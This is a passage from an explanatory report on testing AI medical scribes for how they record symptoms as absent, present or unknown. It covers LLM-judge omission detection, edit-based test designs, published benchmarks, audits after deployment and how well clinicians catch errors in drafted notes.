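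| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged | Cost per note | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps that list the facts, grade their importance and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its importance |
| One long instruction to list and check the facts, with room for the model to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score below 10 |

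The stepwise method flags a note if any critical fact is missing. On a subset of the notes, Fox and colleagues also tried averaging the results for all the facts. The average was only slightly lower for notes with an omission (92.9%) than for complete notes (95.3%), because one missing fact among about 38 has little effect on it. At the same false-alarm rate, the average caught 7.6% of the omissions and the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Overall accuracy has the same problem in the 100-item example.

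Both methods still miss most omissions. In the 57 notes where the removed fact also appeared elsewhere, the stepwise method flagged none and the single instruction flagged four. The surviving mention was usually under a different heading, where a hurried prescriber might not see it. The stepwise method scored 0.66 at detecting added or altered content, worse than all eight simple judges, so a hospital using it would need a second check for invented statements.

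### How far those results apply to statuses

The study does not report how well judges detect invented negatives, which are only some of the 202 additions and alterations. A judge's instructions can also lead it to accept them. The researchers' company uses one of the study's judges in its own products. That judge was told to treat lines such as "denies fevers, chills, weight changes" as standard wording if the doctor had asked about general symptoms, so it could accept "denies chills" when the doctor had asked only about fever. A judge that checks statuses should require a question and a reply for each item.

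The detection rates also changed on real scribe output. Fox and colleagues ran the judges on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes in their earlier study. With the original settings, the stepwise method wrongly flagged 22.4% of the notes with no confirmed error, and the single instruction flagged 44.2%. With a reset threshold, the single instruction caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Some of the false alarms may have been real errors, since stricter reviewers can confirm many more errors. Even so, a hospital should set the threshold using its own notes.

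No independent clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions are failures a doctor would care about. A physician reviewed ten cases in which the stepwise method disagreed with the best simple judge, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the stepwise method every time. But the physician was an author, and the sample was small. Most results come from one family of models that answered without reasoning first. Allowing one simple judge to reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Composo, the company behind the study, also designed the stepwise method.

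### Five edits to a consultation

A tester can avoid some of these problems by changing one detail of a consultation and checking whether the right entry changes. The table gives five such edits, based on the invented chest-pain consultation. To pass, the system must record the correct entry before and after the edit, and no other item's status may change.

| Edit | Correct entry before | Correct entry after |
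|---|---|---|
| Delete the question about breathlessness and the reply | Absent | Unknown, not asked |
| Change the reply about breathlessness from "no" to "yes" | Absent | Present |
| Cover a clear "no" about allergies with noise | Absent | Unknown, no clear answer |
| Move "my heart did race on the stairs" from just after the first "no" to the end of the visit | Present | Present |
| Replace three questions, each answered "no", with "Any fever, cough or leg swelling?" and "No, no cough" | All three absent | Cough absent, fever and leg swelling unknown |

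A system must get both entries right to pass, so it cannot pass by always giving the same answer. A system that records everything as absent fails the second half of the first test, and one that records everything as unknown fails the first half.

A tester can delete the question about breathlessness and the patient's reply, then check whether the system still records "no breathlessness". If it does, the system took the finding from somewhere other than that answer. The tester has to remove any other support for the finding too, such as the doctor's closing summary or a remark that the patient can walk for miles. A scribe that writes only prose also passes if its note leaves out breathlessness, because a short note need not list every question the doctor did not ask.

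A tester who flips a patient's answer may also need to edit the lines that follow, because a doctor who replies "Good" to a patient's "yes" creates a contradiction. The test should also include several ways of saying no, such as "I'm not breathless", "none at all" and "I haven't had any trouble breathing".

**Hiding a reply.** This test works best when the tester hides the reply in the audio. If the tester instead edits the transcript and inserts a marker for an inaudible word, the model gets a warning that real speech recognition may not provide. If the hidden reply is about allergies, a record that leaves the item out does not pass, because a prescriber needs to know that the answer is missing.

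**Delaying a correction.** The tester can move the patient's correction further and further from the first answer to find the distance at which the system starts to miss it. In a second test, the patient instead says "my heart raced at my wedding, years ago". The system should keep current palpitations recorded as absent and add a separate entry for the past episode.

When one question covers several symptoms, the correct result depends on the annotation rules. Under the guideline proposed earlier, a plain "no" to "Any fever, cough or leg swelling?" means all three should be recorded as absent. The tester should include this case too, because otherwise a system could pass by treating every answer to a combined question as unclear.

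Language models can write different notes from the same transcript, so the tester should also run the unedited version several times to see how much the entries vary without any edit. The number of consultations also matters, because a system that passes *n* independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That is 10% after 30 tests and 1% after 300.

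### Published tests with edited text

Cohen and colleagues published edited consultations that cover some of these cases. They used a language model to alter 20% of each transcript in ACI-Bench and PriMock57 in one of five ways. It removed whole turns, replaced medical terms with similar-sounding words ("lipid" became "livid"), replaced explicit facts with phrases such as "same as last time", put the doctor's terms into everyday language, or replaced physical details with phrases such as "this side".

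They then measured what share of the facts in the reference note appeared in an AI-written one. For ACI-Bench, the share was 87.3% with the original transcripts, 81.8% with sound-alike errors, 67.7% with vague references and 61.3% with missing turns. Some loss is unavoidable, since no system can record information it never received. The score is the same whether a note marks a missing item as unknown or leaves it out, and a lucky guess raises the score. To test statuses with these transcripts, a developer would need to update the correct labels after each edit.

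The same study tested software that fills gaps by asking the clinician short questions. In one example, the patient's answer about how long the chest pain had lasted was unintelligible, and asking the clinician one question raised the share of recorded facts from 67% to 82%. But of 21,309 questions about real visits, 9% made the result worse, most commonly because the software rewrote its output even though the clinician's answer contained nothing new. A useful sixth test is therefore to answer the software's question with "I'm not sure" and check that the entry stays unknown.

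Research on language models in general gives further reasons to vary the wording of negatives. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy changed greatly when a negation with the same meaning was written as a prefix, as in "unlikely", instead of as "not". It also cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. Those questions concerned ethics, so the percentages do not carry over to symptoms, but a test that uses only "no" could miss a similar weakness.

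*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a benchmark made by negating questions from existing tests and checking the edited questions with software, language models and people. A medical version needs equally careful checking, because if an edit missed a second mention of the symptom in the transcript, a correct system would be marked wrong.

### Tracing negatives after deployment

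A scribe can pass every test and get worse later, for instance when the vendor changes the model. Hospitals can watch for this if the software links each negative to the words that support it.

*AegisVox* (2026), which describes software for removing private details from medical conversations, includes instructions for a judge that could be adapted to test whether a system keeps the statuses apart. The judge compares the original conversation with the altered one, counts any change in negation or certainty as a failure, and must give the numbers of the relevant segments instead of copying their text. A scribe that stores segment numbers lets the reader look up the exact words in the transcript, which a model might misquote.

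Hospital staff could then count each week the negatives that have no linked segment and those whose segment does not name the symptom. The second group will include correct entries, such as "no palpitations" linked to a remark about a steady heartbeat. Someone still has to read a sample to check whether the linked words support the entry.

### Auditing a sample of notes

Taylor and colleagues had doctors rate about one in 20 of their AI-drafted notes. A hospital could routinely audit a similar share, but it should draw the notes at random, since doctors who choose which notes to rate might pick unusual ones. It should also give reviewers the recordings. If 1% of notes recorded "no allergies" when nobody had established that, a random sample of 400 would include about four of them.

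Four cases are too few to show whether a change in the software helped, so the hospital should also audit notes that are more likely to have errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38% of the 141 British GPs who used scribes said errors were more common when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% said the same of patients with complex histories. Notes containing negatives without a linked segment are another group to audit. The hospital should report these results separately, because including them would overstate the error rate for all notes.

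Doctors' corrections to drafts are easier to collect but give incomplete information. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians frequently correct details such as names, doses and test results, and reorganise the text. A negative finding left unedited may be right, or the clinician may not have noticed it. The GPs also differed in how much they edited, with 41% saying they corrected nearly all the documentation and 16% saying they corrected 10% of it or less.

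### Do clinicians catch the errors?

The usual safeguard is that a clinician reads the draft before signing it. *From authoring to editing* points out that this works only if the clinician is good at spotting errors and actually reviews the note, and argues that studies of scribes in use have measured neither. A few experiments have tested how well clinicians spot errors in other kinds of document.

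PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so they did not share the weakness that Fox and colleagues found in automated judges. The physicians had no recording to check, and replying to a message differs from reviewing a note about a patient they have just seen.

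Having the source helps, but reviewers still overlook many omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to review AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays with the source text beside them. In 38 reviews without further help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. In 37 reviews, software also highlighted source sentences that it judged important and missing from the summary. Together, the clinicians and the software found 79.0% of the omissions. Reviews took about 11 minutes in both cases.

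The effect on the finished summaries is less clear. Clinicians' own detection rose to 60.3%, but the rise could be due to chance. In an automated check, editing appeared to reduce omissions by similar amounts with and without the highlights. The clinicians also corrected unsupported sentences about equally often whether or not the software had flagged them. A flag beside "no leg swelling" might therefore do little unless the clinician has to accept or reject the entry.

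The software in *CARE* lets a hospital set a limit on the average share of omissions left unflagged, then chooses its thresholds from local examples. Bedi and colleagues suggest a lower limit for discharge medication plans than for documents that someone will later check against the source. A lower limit produces more flags. At the 15% limit they tested, the software highlighted 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts and about two-thirds in one set of long hospital records.

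A wrong suggestion can also mislead clinicians who have all the evidence in front of them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which had a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Judging a mammogram is harder than checking whether a doctor asked about sweating, so the effect on notes may be smaller.

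None of these experiments planted an invented negative in a consultation note. A hospital could do so with simulated consultations, which put no patients at risk. Clinicians would interview actors, then review draft notes to which a researcher had added two or three negatives that nobody established. Half of the drafts would show the supporting words beside each negative, or a blank space if there were none. The researchers would count the planted negatives that clinicians removed and the true negatives they removed by mistake, and measure how long each review took.
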